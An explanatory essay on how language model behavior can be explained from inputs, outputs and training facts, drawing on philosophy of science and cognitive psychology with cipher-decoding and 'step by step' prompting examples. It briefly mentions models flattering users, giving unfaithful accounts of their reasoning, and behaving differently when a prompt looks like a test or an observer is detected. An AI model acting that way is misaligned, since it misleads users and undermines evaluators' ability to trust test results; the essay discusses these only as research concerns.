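# Explaining language model behavior without looking inside: what counts as an explanation, and when it predicts new cases

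## What does it mean to explain a language model from the outside?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do tools that write software or answer customers' questions. The rules a model uses to turn a question into an answer come from training on large amounts of data rather than from a programmer, and even its developers often cannot say how it reached a particular answer.

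Some researchers explain a language model's behavior by tracing the calculations inside it, while others work from the outside, using its inputs, its outputs and what people know about its training. Psychologists and economists have long studied people from the outside, with little or no view of the brain. Outside explanations of language models are common too. For example, someone might say that a model made a mistake because the right answer was an unusual sentence, or that it agreed with a user because it tends to flatter. Some of these accounts only redescribe the behavior rather than explain it, and it isn't always easy to tell which ones do.

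### How developers make a model, and how people use it

A language model is built around a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. As text passes through the network, each unit produces a number called its activation. During training, whenever the network's output misses the target, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the output would be a little closer next time.

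The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, describes training as a series of stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. A language model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, using text largely from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to be helpful.

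Post-training then shapes the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is right. After the model goes on sale, outside researchers can sometimes fine-tune it further on data they choose and observe what changes.

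The text that a user gives the model is called the prompt, and the company running the service often adds its own instructions before it. The network uses all of this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, while higher settings give less likely tokens a greater chance. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer.

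A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, a researcher who asks once and gets "no" has learned little. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of the social sciences, therefore proposes measuring the whole distribution of answers. Its minimum standard for a study is to report that distribution, the number of draws and the temperature.

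### Where the outside ends

A language model's internals are its weights, its activations and its circuits (groups of units that together carry out some step of the calculation). Black-box evidence is what a researcher can learn without examining them: inputs, outputs and known facts about training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on internals, puts much of this contrast into symbols. A model is a function f_θ from a set of possible inputs X to a set of outputs Y, where θ stands for the weights. Behavioral study works with pairs (x, f_θ(x)), where x comes from a finite test set D that is usually a tiny part of X. Mechanistic study examines θ and the activations. The notation leaves out the random draw that produces each answer, so it is safer to read f_θ(x) as a distribution over answers than as one answer.

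People who audit AI systems classify evidence more finely, by what the auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, and white-box access gives the full system, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and other facts about how the developer built the system. An explanation from the outside can use black-box access and whatever outside-the-box access reveals about training.

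A few kinds of evidence are hard to classify as internal or external, such as the probabilities that the network assigns to its possible outputs. Casper and colleagues class them as grey-box information. So do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, who point out that an evaluator may be able to use them to work out trade secrets such as the dimensions of the network. But Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, count the probability distribution as part of the behavior. For the purpose of explanation they seem to be right, because anyone can estimate the same probabilities by giving the model the same prompt thousands of times and counting the answers. A direct readout only saves that work, which is considerable for an answer that turns up once in a million tries.

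A chain of thought is text that the model produces, and Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box access. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some studies treat only the final output as the model's behavior, while others include the intermediate steps. A chain of thought doesn't show the network's internal computation. The steps do affect the answer, because they become part of the network's input when it computes the next token, but they may leave out the answer's real cause.

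The same caution applies to a model's statements about itself. If a user asks how the model decoded a secret message, the reply may be that it shifted each letter back in turn. That reply is another output that needs explaining. Casper and colleagues note that language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to be faithful to the reasoning behind them.

The classifications conflict on where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) groups the data with the weights on the white-box side, because its scheme is based on what an investigator possesses and a model's owner typically has both. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, white-box access typically excludes the data. Who holds the files matters a lot to an auditor, but less to someone asking what kind of explanation the files can support.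 For that question, it is fairly clear that training data belongs with black-box evidence, because a fact about the training text is a fact about the model's history, more like a person's upbringing than their brain.

Some methods trace an answer back to particular training documents. Barez and colleagues distinguish these methods from mechanistic analysis because they attribute the behavior to the data without examining the computation in between. But many of them rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the output and cannot be calculated without access to the weights. Searching the training text for matching passages doesn't require the weights, so only the search provides black-box evidence, even when both methods identify the same document.

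The training objective, the target that training pushes the model towards, is the easiest case. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) say that people understand this aspect of the systems well because people defined it. Fine-tuning experiments also count as external if the researcher afterwards reads only the outputs, because the evidence is then a known change in training and a visible change in behavior. Auditors usually classify fine-tuning as grey-box or white-box access, with good reason, since it alters the weights.

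### Four things that may need explaining

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum. With language models, it may be a single answer, a repeated effect, an ability or a lasting disposition, and an explanation that works for one of these can be useless for another.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then a leading model, messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, for example, "How" becomes "Ipx". One message, with a shift of twelve, stood for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

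Why that answer? The same sentence came out perfectly when the shift was thirteen, a version of the cipher that people often use online to hide spoilers. The rarity of the twelve-letter shift may therefore help to explain why GPT-4 went wrong on one message and not on the other. It does nothing to explain the apocalypse. For a single answer, the explanation has to get down to particulars: this prompt, this version of the model and, at any temperature above zero, this draw. (McCoy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so luck of the draw is not a likely culprit here.)

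A repeated effect needs a different kind of explanation. Over many messages, GPT-4 decoded common sentences more often than rare ones, with 51% correct against 13% for the least probable word sequences. This is a behavioral regularity, a stable relation between kinds of input and kinds of output, and explaining it means finding the variable that makes the difference. Sentence length and word length could also affect accuracy, so the researchers built their less probable sentences by swapping in words of the same length, then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. This control makes probability a much better candidate.

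GPT-4's ability to decode these messages at all also needs explaining. To explain an ability is to show what it consists of, and decoding a shift cipher seems to require at least a grasp of spelling, the order of the alphabet and some counting. McCoy and colleagues tested the spelling, and GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a thousand words correctly. But abilities are hard to establish because researchers only see performance, the result on a particular occasion, and have to infer competence, the underlying ability. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, so it seems wrong to say either that it can count or that it can't. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, never that it is incapable of them.

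Sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user's views, is a lasting disposition. An auditor might look for it by checking whether a model's answers shift when the user claims to be conservative or liberal. A single answer, whether flattering or blunt, can't settle whether the model has the disposition. An explanation has to include what triggers the behavior, how widely it extends and what in the model's training keeps it in place, and "It agreed with the user because it is sycophantic" includes none of these. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) adds that terms like sycophancy and deception, whose definitions refer to a model's beliefs and intentions, describe behavior usefully only if researchers can predict what a model does from the beliefs they elicit from it.

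### Describing, predicting and explaining

Suppose a researcher writes that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded more of the common sentences than of the rare ones in a particular test set. That is a description of how the model did on the sentences tested, and it implies nothing about how the model would do on others.

A prediction goes further, and researchers usually check one with a held-out test. They first set some messages aside, then find a pattern in the rest and see whether it holds for the ones set aside. If all the messages came from the same news site, the held-out ones are in-distribution, meaning they are the same kind of case as the ones used to find the pattern. Messages from court judgments, or in a cipher that replaces each letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, would be out-of-distribution. If the pattern holds for the held-out news messages, there is some reason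 to trust it on other news messages and less reason to trust it on court judgments, though it is hard to say how much less.

A case can be out-of-distribution relative to the researcher's account of a model or relative to the model's training data. A court judgment may be new to the account and yet appear in the training data, perhaps many times. This problem undermines many tests, because a researcher who keeps a set of questions out of the analysis may still not know whether the developer kept them out of the training data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score.

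An explanation gives a reason for the pattern. McCoy and colleagues started with a reason and derived the pattern from it. They argued that a network trained to predict text will rarely rule out all but one candidate sentence when it decodes a message, and that it will tend to choose the remaining candidate that is most probable as a piece of text. This would make it more accurate on common sentences than on rare ones, although the cipher works the same way for both. They add in a footnote that they do not claim the network carries out this weighing step by step. If they are right, we can also predict how models that nobody has built would behave. For example, training a model on text full of scrambled word lists should shrink the gap between common sentences and scrambled ones.

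People can predict a model's behavior without knowing the reason for it. Suppose someone noticed that GPT-4 fails on exactly the messages that an older model also gets wrong. They could use this pattern to predict GPT-4's failures, but they still wouldn't know why either model fails.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) includes a table that lists explanation as the goal of studying internals and prediction as the goal of studying behavior. The cipher case doesn't fit that division very well. McCoy and colleagues used no internals, yet they offered a reason for the errors and based their prediction on it. A defender of the table could reply that a reason without a mechanism is at best a partial explanation.

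### What outsiders have to go on

Many people can study a language model only from the outside. Ku and colleagues point out that the companies behind many leading models share neither the weights nor the training data, so behavior is often the only evidence available. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that even the outside experts who test new models for dangerous capabilities often got only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Two such groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a European code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A regulator investigating an accident typically has similarly limited access.

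Access to the facts about training varies just as much. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, separates models with only public weights from models whose training data and code are also substantially open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one of the most open models. Anyone can download all its training datasets and a saved copy of the model from each stage of post-training, so a skeptic can check a claim that some kind of sentence is rare in the training data. For GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues had to rely on how common things are in internet text generally. The provider of a closed model can also replace it between tests without telling anyone, so *AI Behavioral Science* treats findings about such models as observations from a particular date.

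People have to decide whether to use language models, and for what. A hospital that tests a model on five hundred patient questions will then use it on questions it hasn't tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* nevertheless makes a case for black-box testing, on the grounds that it examines the same system people will use and that auditors can repeat the tests as often as they like. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed" to be faithful to behavior in practice, because some models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, and two models can agree on every test question while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails when the questions change.

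Casper and colleagues state more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The hospital is making such an assumption, perhaps without knowing it. A good explanation of why the model got the first five hundred questions right would at least give the hospital a better assumption than that the next question will be like the earlier ones.

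## Does an explanation have to describe a mechanism?

If a hospital asks why its model got five hundred questions right, one engineer might point to the wording of the questions, another to the medical text in the training data, and a third to a group of units inside the network. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about which kinds of answers count as explanations. Some think an explanation must include a law, some think it must show what would have happened if things had been different, and some think it must describe the working parts.

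### Explaining by deriving from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms too, and the column rises because mercury expands much more than glass. Part of this account states particular conditions, such as that the tube is made of glass and is now in hot water. The rest states general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, these statements logically entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

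Hempel and Oppenheim write the conditions as C₁, …, Cₖ, the laws as L₁, …, Lᵣ, and the description of the event as E. They set four requirements. E must follow logically from the Cs and Ls. The derivation must need at least one law. The Cs and Ls must be testable by observation or experiment. They must also be true, because if good evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct for years and then stop being correct when somebody found contrary evidence.

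Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explanation and prediction differ only in whether the argument is given after the event or before it. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is therefore not fully adequate. Their example is the claim that a car turned over because a tire blew out. Many cars with a blown tire stay upright, so the blowout alone would not have been enough to predict the accident.

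Like the explanation of the blown tire, most everyday explanations of language models give a condition but no law. One example is "It got the message wrong because the sentence was unusual," yet GPT-4 decoded some very unusual sentences correctly. To meet the 1948 standard, a researcher would need a true general law about the model from which the wrong answer follows. When the software draws each token at random, the researcher can at best find a statistical law about the percentage of wrong answers. Hempel and Oppenheim set statistical laws aside, and Hempel did not publish an account of statistical explanation until 1962.

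According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent debate begins with this account, and much of it has consisted of counterexamples. The best known is about a flagpole. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon and the pole's shadow has length s, then the pole's height is h = s × tan θ. Someone who knows the height and the angle can derive the length of the shadow, and that seems to explain the shadow. But they could also derive the height from the shadow and the angle, and the shadow doesn't seem to explain why the pole is so tall.

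The other classic case is the barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) take this example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon and point out that the storm would come even if someone smashed every barometer. Low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

Counterexamples like the flagpole and the barometer also exist for language models. Suppose it were a law that models make more mistakes on text that is rare in their training data. A researcher could then infer from a model's mistakes which text was rare. Holtzman and Tan suggest a similar inference, that the prompts which bring out a behavior can hint at the training data behind it. Such inferences may be useful, but the mistakes don't explain why the text was rare.

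In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe research which found that the false statements models make up tend to come in more story-like text. They suggest giving extra scrutiny to answers that read like stories. That seems sensible, but the style may predict made-up statements without causing them. A request for details the model doesn't have might produce both. In that case, telling the model to write more drily would change the style but wouldn't stop it from making things up.

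### Explaining by what would change

The philosopher James Woodward developed an account, interventionism, that deals with both counterexamples. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, summarize its central idea. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the system stay fixed. An intervention is a change to one variable that leaves the other causes of the outcome as they were. If X is something that can be present (1) or absent (0), the test is whether

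P(Y | set X = 1) ≠ P(Y | set X = 0).

The word "set" matters here. Storms are common on days when the barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a taller pole casts a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow, for example by moving a lamp, doesn't make the pole taller.

On this view, an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Siegel and Craver give the example of Anna, who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. We can use it to estimate how big the balloon would have been if Anna had heated it less. The law explains the pop even though it doesn't describe the gas's molecules.

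The gas law isn't exactly true of any real gas, and it is very inaccurate at very high pressures. Woodward can still count it as explanatory because he requires invariance, not a law without exceptions. Invariance is the range of changes under which a regularity continues to hold. This standard suits language models much better, since nobody has found laws of their behavior that hold without exception. An interventionist will ask about a claim which variable makes the difference, whether anyone has changed it while holding the rest fixed, and for which models, tasks and wordings the effect persists.

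The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, notes that physicists can explain why a disc of gas around a black hole behaves like a thick fluid, even though they can't intervene on the disc. Similarly, users of a closed model can't change its training data. A claim about what the model would do if the developer had trained it differently can still be explanatory, but it is much harder to check.

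### Explaining by the working parts

Philosophers known as mechanists hold that a model can fit the data well without explaining them. (Here "model" usually means a scientist's model of something, such as a set of equations for a nerve cell.) Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, distinguishes models that explain from models that only describe or predict accurately. Craver's standard example of mere description is an equation that relates the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane to how easily charged particles pass through. Weiskopf objects that description and explanation aren't so sharply separated,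 because even this equation can be used to predict what would happen in some conditions that nobody has tried.

The mechanists are surely right about explanations that only rename what they are meant to explain. In an old joke that Siegel and Craver repeat, a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just the power to put people to sleep. "It agreed with the user because it is sycophantic" has the same problem.

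Craver and Kaplan call an account a phenomenal model if it describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but leaves out the internal causal structure. Accounts of language models based on black-box evidence fit this description almost exactly, so Craver and Kaplan seem to rule out any explanation from the outside. Woodward and others read the mechanists this way, and objected that by the same standard the gas law would explain nothing.

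Siegel and Craver answer that the critics confuse two kinds of question. An etiological explanation gives the causes that led to something, while a constitutive explanation shows how the parts of a system work together to do what it does. For example, the human kidney regulates the concentration of the blood. An etiological explanation of this describes how the kidney evolved and how it grows in the embryo, and a constitutive one describes how its filters and loops are organized. Only constitutive explanations need to map onto a mechanism. The gas law therefore explains why Anna's balloon popped, but it can't explain why gases expand as they warm, because it only states that they do. Craver and Kaplan accept Woodward's account of causes.

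The requirement to describe a mechanism is also weaker than it sounds. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) criticizes Kaplan and Craver, taking them to hold that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. Siegel and Craver deny this. They say that a constitutive explanation has to reveal some of the mechanism, but that completeness doesn't make it explain more. This matters because a complete account of a large language model's mechanisms may be out of reach. Holtzman and Tan call reverse-engineering billions of parameters "costly if not impossible". That difficulty doesn't settle whether an explanation has to describe a mechanism, since a mechanistic explanation can be hard to get and still be the only one that answers the question, and mechanists never demanded a complete one.

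If Siegel and Craver's view is representative of mechanists, then a mechanist can accept a prompt as part of the explanation of an answer, and facts about training as part of the explanation of a lasting tendency, much as evolution is part of why kidneys do what they do. An outsider can't explain how the trained network gets from the prompt to the answer, but can still explain a good deal, more than one would expect from the 2011 slogan about mapping.

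### Can anyone say how a system works without naming its parts?

Weiskopf thinks mechanists demand too much even of explanations of how something works. Psychologists often explain an ability by functional analysis, breaking it down into simpler abilities that together produce it, and they may not say where in the brain these reside. For example, a child can do division because the child can copy numbers, multiply, add and so on. Craver objects that if the simpler abilities match no real components, the analysis either redescribes the original ability or shows only how it might work.

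A how-possibly model is a conjecture about what could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the components, activities and organization that do produce it. Evidence moves a model from the first kind toward the second. Weiskopf points out that the model's content can't make the difference, because a model can be accurate while it is still a conjecture. Researchers can get evidence about a functional analysis without examining the brain. For example, they can test whether the child multiplies correctly when there is no division to do. If the child can't multiply at all, the analysis was wrong, whereas a redescription couldn't be refuted this way.

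This seems a good reply, but several analyses can fit the same behavior. Linguists can write different grammars that predict the same sentences, and Weiskopf agrees that a grammar the speaker doesn't have explains nothing about the speaker. He also allows that facts about internal structure may help decide between competing analyses. So a functional model may explain behavior without describing the parts, but we may be unable to tell from behavior alone which functional model is correct. The problem is worse with language models than with children, since a network may have learned a method that no psychologist would think to list.

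In the post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf goes further and holds that a psychological model can be complete without anyone mapping it onto the brain. Ross challenges the mechanist framework with a case from neuroscience that fits it badly and is closer to what philosophers call a minimal model explanation. Such explanations leave out the details of particular systems because systems with quite different details behave alike. Suppose twenty language models of different designs all made the same odd mistake. A diagram of the circuits in one of them would not explain why the other nineteen make it too, whereas something common to their training might. This is perhaps the best argument for explaining language models without looking inside them.

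A conjecture can be useful even if it is never confirmed. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of counters are placed on a grid and a counter moves if fewer than about a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. Segregated neighborhoods form even with this weak preference. The model undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any real city is segregated. Similarly, showing that a language model could pass a test by matching familiar phrases weakens the claim that it must have reasoned its way through, even though it doesn't establish how the model passed.

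### "Let's think step by step"

Holtzman and Tan offer a simple example of a claim about prompts that an experiment could refute, namely that models score higher on mathematics benchmarks when the prompt ends with "let's think step by step". A researcher could test this on one model by giving it the same thousand problems with and without the phrase, at temperature zero and with everything else the same. In a made-up result, the model gets 500 right without the phrase and 700 right with it. What would the researcher have explained?

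On the law-based account, this result doesn't explain very much yet. If it were a true law that this model solves about 70% of such problems when the phrase is present, we could derive, with high probability, that it will solve about 70% of the next batch, but not that it will solve problem 12. The derivation would work just as well if the phrase only predicted success without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm, although the design of the experiment gives us good reason to think that the phrase does have an effect.

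An interventionist can also test a counterfactual about a single answer. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong without the phrase and right with it. At temperature zero, a researcher who has run both prompts can say that the answer would have been wrong had the phrase been absent. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who would remember the problem the second time. Holtzman and Tan similarly call it a luxury to go back to the same subject and alter the experiment.

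But "everything else the same" is harder than it sounds. The phrase makes the prompt longer. It sounds like a teacher. It also leads the model to write out its working, which makes the answer longer and gives the network more computation before it commits itself. Any of these might be the variable that matters, and the researcher has changed them all at once. The obvious next step is to run more versions:

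- an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the phrase, to see whether length alone helps
- the phrase followed by an instruction to give only the final answer, to see whether the benefit depends on the written steps
- a row of dots where the steps would go, to see whether the extra computation is enough

The last of these is a serious possibility. Holtzman and Tan cite later work showing that models could use extra computation without "thinking" out loud. The interventionist will also want to know how far the effect extends. Many recent models write out their steps without being asked, and the phrase may have little or no effect on them.

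The mechanist's verdict depends on the question. The phrase is a cause of the extra correct answers, so it belongs in an etiological explanation of why the model did better in the second round. But the experiment only makes the question of why the phrase helps more precise. Holtzman and Tan suggest that written-out reasoning and correct answers tend to occur together in the training text, so a prompt that elicits one also elicits the other. This explanation is also etiological, and for now it's a how-possibly story. Someone could test it by training small models on text in which the worked solutions are mostly wrong.

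Weiskopf's approach would allow another kind of answer. Perhaps the model splits the problem up, keeps the intermediate results in the text and reads them back when it needs them. This explains how the model works without mentioning circuits, and researchers can test it behaviorally. They can change a number in the middle of the written steps, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model was not using the written steps in the way proposed.

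### Is prompting a science?

Holtzman and Tan distinguish prompt engineering, the search for the wording that scores best, regardless of why it works, from prompt science, the practice of varying prompts to discover and confirm regularities in the output. They regard prompt science as behavioral science. They say that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things by playing card games with it that we would struggle to learn by dissection. Researchers can look for causes by intervening on the input as well as on weights and activations. They think the field is prejudiced in assuming that a rigorous statement about a language model has to be about its weights.

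People usually complain that prompts are brittle, since a trivial change can alter the answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that the change may not be trivial to the model. Perhaps a well-placed comma appeared alongside correct mathematics in the training data. An interventionist should accept that the comma's effect is a real finding and that it may be a clue to something in the training. But a regularity that a comma can destroy has very little invariance, so relying on it for the next prompt would be rash.

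Elsewhere they overstate their case. They write that language models don't suffer from observer effects, but Friedman and Duede warn that a model's behavior can change when it detects an observer. They also argue that the only truly faithful explanation of an answer would be the entire computation, which would be useless. That may be so, but it doesn't count against Craver and Kaplan, who ask for only part of the mechanism.

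Millière and Buckner take the opposite view. They hold that inputs and outputs are too little evidence about how a system gets from one to the other, and that serious research on what language models can do has to look inside. But they are cautious about a common method of doing so, which is to train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read some piece of information from the network's activations. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Similarly, information that a probe finds may correlate with the model's behavior without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes, just as they would change the inputs when studying the model from outside.

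Friedman and Duede go further and argue that research on internals depends on behavior. Suppose researchers find an internal state that seems to function as a belief. The same state might also fit the description of mere acceptance, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. To tell which it is, they would have to vary the situation and watch what the model does.

Their supporting examples come from a well-known argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. One is that nobody who studied a single ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists. A more detailed example involves weakly electric fish. When two of them meet, each adjusts its electric field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they later watched the fish hunt, they learned that broad signals like these were mainly communication,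 while prey gave off narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

The fish are a good example, but their story ends with the discovery of a mechanism. It shows that researchers can learn from behavior what to look for and what a part is for. It doesn't show that they can explain behavior without studying the part, and Friedman and Duede don't quite claim this. They say that work on internals has merit but isn't the largest part of the explanation. They propose varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and conversation history, and using severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Famous mathematics problems are not a severe test of whether a model can do mathematics, because the answers may have been in its training data. Friedman and Duede also accept that behavior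 in one context may not carry over to another, which limits what researchers can predict from it.

Some of this dispute arises because people are explaining different things. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, sorts explanations by level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. It applies the scheme to research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and on grokking, in which a network in training suddenly begins to handle new cases long after it has memorized its training examples. The step-by-step experiment concerns a whole model at the moment of use, while a study of grokking has to follow a network through its training, and a circuit diagram describes part of one network. All three accounts could be correct at once. Classifying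 explanations this way can prevent some pointless arguments, but it doesn't make any of the explanations true.

### From prediction to explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on choosing a philosophy. The paper is about using language models to explain the decisions of people, but its argument applies equally well when the language model is the thing we want to explain. Wang separates three claims:

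| Claim | What it says | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The account captures patterns in what people choose | Accuracy on new cases |
| Rationale | The account gives a plausible reason for the choice | Judgments that it is coherent and informative |
| Explanation | The account tracks what produced, constrained or shaped the choice | Evidence tied to a stated target, which weaker rivals could not also pass |

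Success at the first two doesn't guarantee success at the third. If people turn down a gamble, the cause might be a special dislike of losses, a general dislike of risk, a rule of thumb or noise, and more than one of these may fit the data. A program could predict the choices from correlations and then pass its predictions to a second program that writes fluent psychological explanations for them. Wang calls this a predictor followed by a narrator. People can narrate too, as in research Wang cites where they gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

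Wang says that to count as an explanation, an account should state its target, beat the weaker rival accounts that the study's own design makes plausible, use a kind of test that suits the target, and make claims only about the tasks and populations tested. This is a minimum standard and doesn't answer Craver or Weiskopf, because Wang leaves open whether the target is a mechanism, a cause or something else.

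In the step-by-step experiment, if the phrase also helps on problems that the researcher kept aside, that supports a prediction. "It gives the model time to think" is a rationale. It becomes a candidate for an explanation once someone says whether "time" means written steps or just more computation, and then runs the version with the dots. If the dots help as much as the steps do, the steps' content was probably not the reason. Without that test, a rationale is too easy to produce, because if the phrase had lowered the model's accuracy, someone could have said that it made the model overthink.

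## What does cognitive psychology ask of a behavioral explanation?

Cognitive psychologists study abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning, mostly by giving people tasks and recording what they do. They have long had to deal with explanations that sound right and fit the results but get the cause wrong. Much of their training is in detecting such explanations, and most of the methods they learn also work on language models.

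### A named effect still needs explaining

When people watch a speaker's lips form one consonant while the soundtrack plays another, they often hear something closer to the consonant they see. Psychologists call this the McGurk effect. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, points out that nobody would cite it to explain why a listener heard the wrong consonant, because hearing the wrong consonant in these conditions is the McGurk effect. Cummins thinks the same is true of every law in psychology. Such laws are explananda, or things to be explained, and experimenters spend most of their effort discovering and confirming them.

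If a language model tends to pick the first option in a multiple-choice list, a researcher can call this a primacy effect and predict what the model will do with the next list, but still not know why. Unlike Hempel and Oppenheim, Cummins separates explanation from prediction. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and Newton's explanation of the tides didn't make the tables more accurate. We also understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, although we have no hope of predicting its path.

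Cummins probably goes too far in saying that laws never explain, since we can use the gas law to work out how large Anna's balloon would have been with less heat. But his warning applies to research on language models, where researchers find new effects much faster than they explain them.

According to Cummins, psychologists mainly want to explain abilities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. They do this by functional analysis, which breaks an ability into simpler ones and shows how these are organized to produce it. For example, an assembly line can produce a car although each worker on it can do only one or two simple jobs. An analysis explains more when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, so that more of the explanation depends on how they are organized. By this standard, saying that a model solves a problem by reasoning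 about it explains almost nothing. Cummins also requires that the analysis eventually reach abilities that we can explain by the system's own structure. Otherwise, we have no reason to think it describes how this system produces the ability rather than how some system could.

### Which of Marr's levels can behavior reach?

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can study any system that processes information at three levels. At the computational level, we ask what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, we ask what steps and internal representations it uses. At the implementation level, we ask how its physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the bill. One register might add digit by digit and another might count upwards,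 and either could run on gears or on a chip.

Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models. At the computational level, behavior tells us a good deal. Researchers know the training objective and can derive predictions from it, as McCoy and colleagues did with the ciphers. They can also compare a model's answers with an ideal. For any two events A and B, the probabilities should satisfy

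P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

When researchers asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities separately, the sum deviated systematically from zero, in a pattern similar to people's. So GPT-4's estimates did not come from one consistent set of probabilities, but the result doesn't show how GPT-4 produced them.

Behavior gives only indirect evidence about the algorithmic level. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. Both give correct products, so we can't tell them apart by their answers. But the adding machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. These times are good evidence of the method because they are a side effect of it.

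Response times that fit repeated addition don't prove that a machine multiplies that way, because a machine using another method could calculate how long repeated addition would take and time its answers to match. Cummins suggests trying very large numbers, where calculating the fake delay might itself take noticeable time. More generally, researchers can test cases that an imitator would be unlikely to get right. Language models raise a similar problem because their training text is full of descriptions of human mistakes, so a model might reproduce a mistake without sharing the process that causes it in people.

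The implementation level can't be studied from the outside. Ku and colleagues add that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks, so someone who studies only behavior may find that some questions about the algorithm's steps are questions about circuits.

### Making rival explanations disagree

An experiment can support an explanation only if another explanation predicted a different result. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so researchers who study these models rely less on response times and more on errors than Cummins does.

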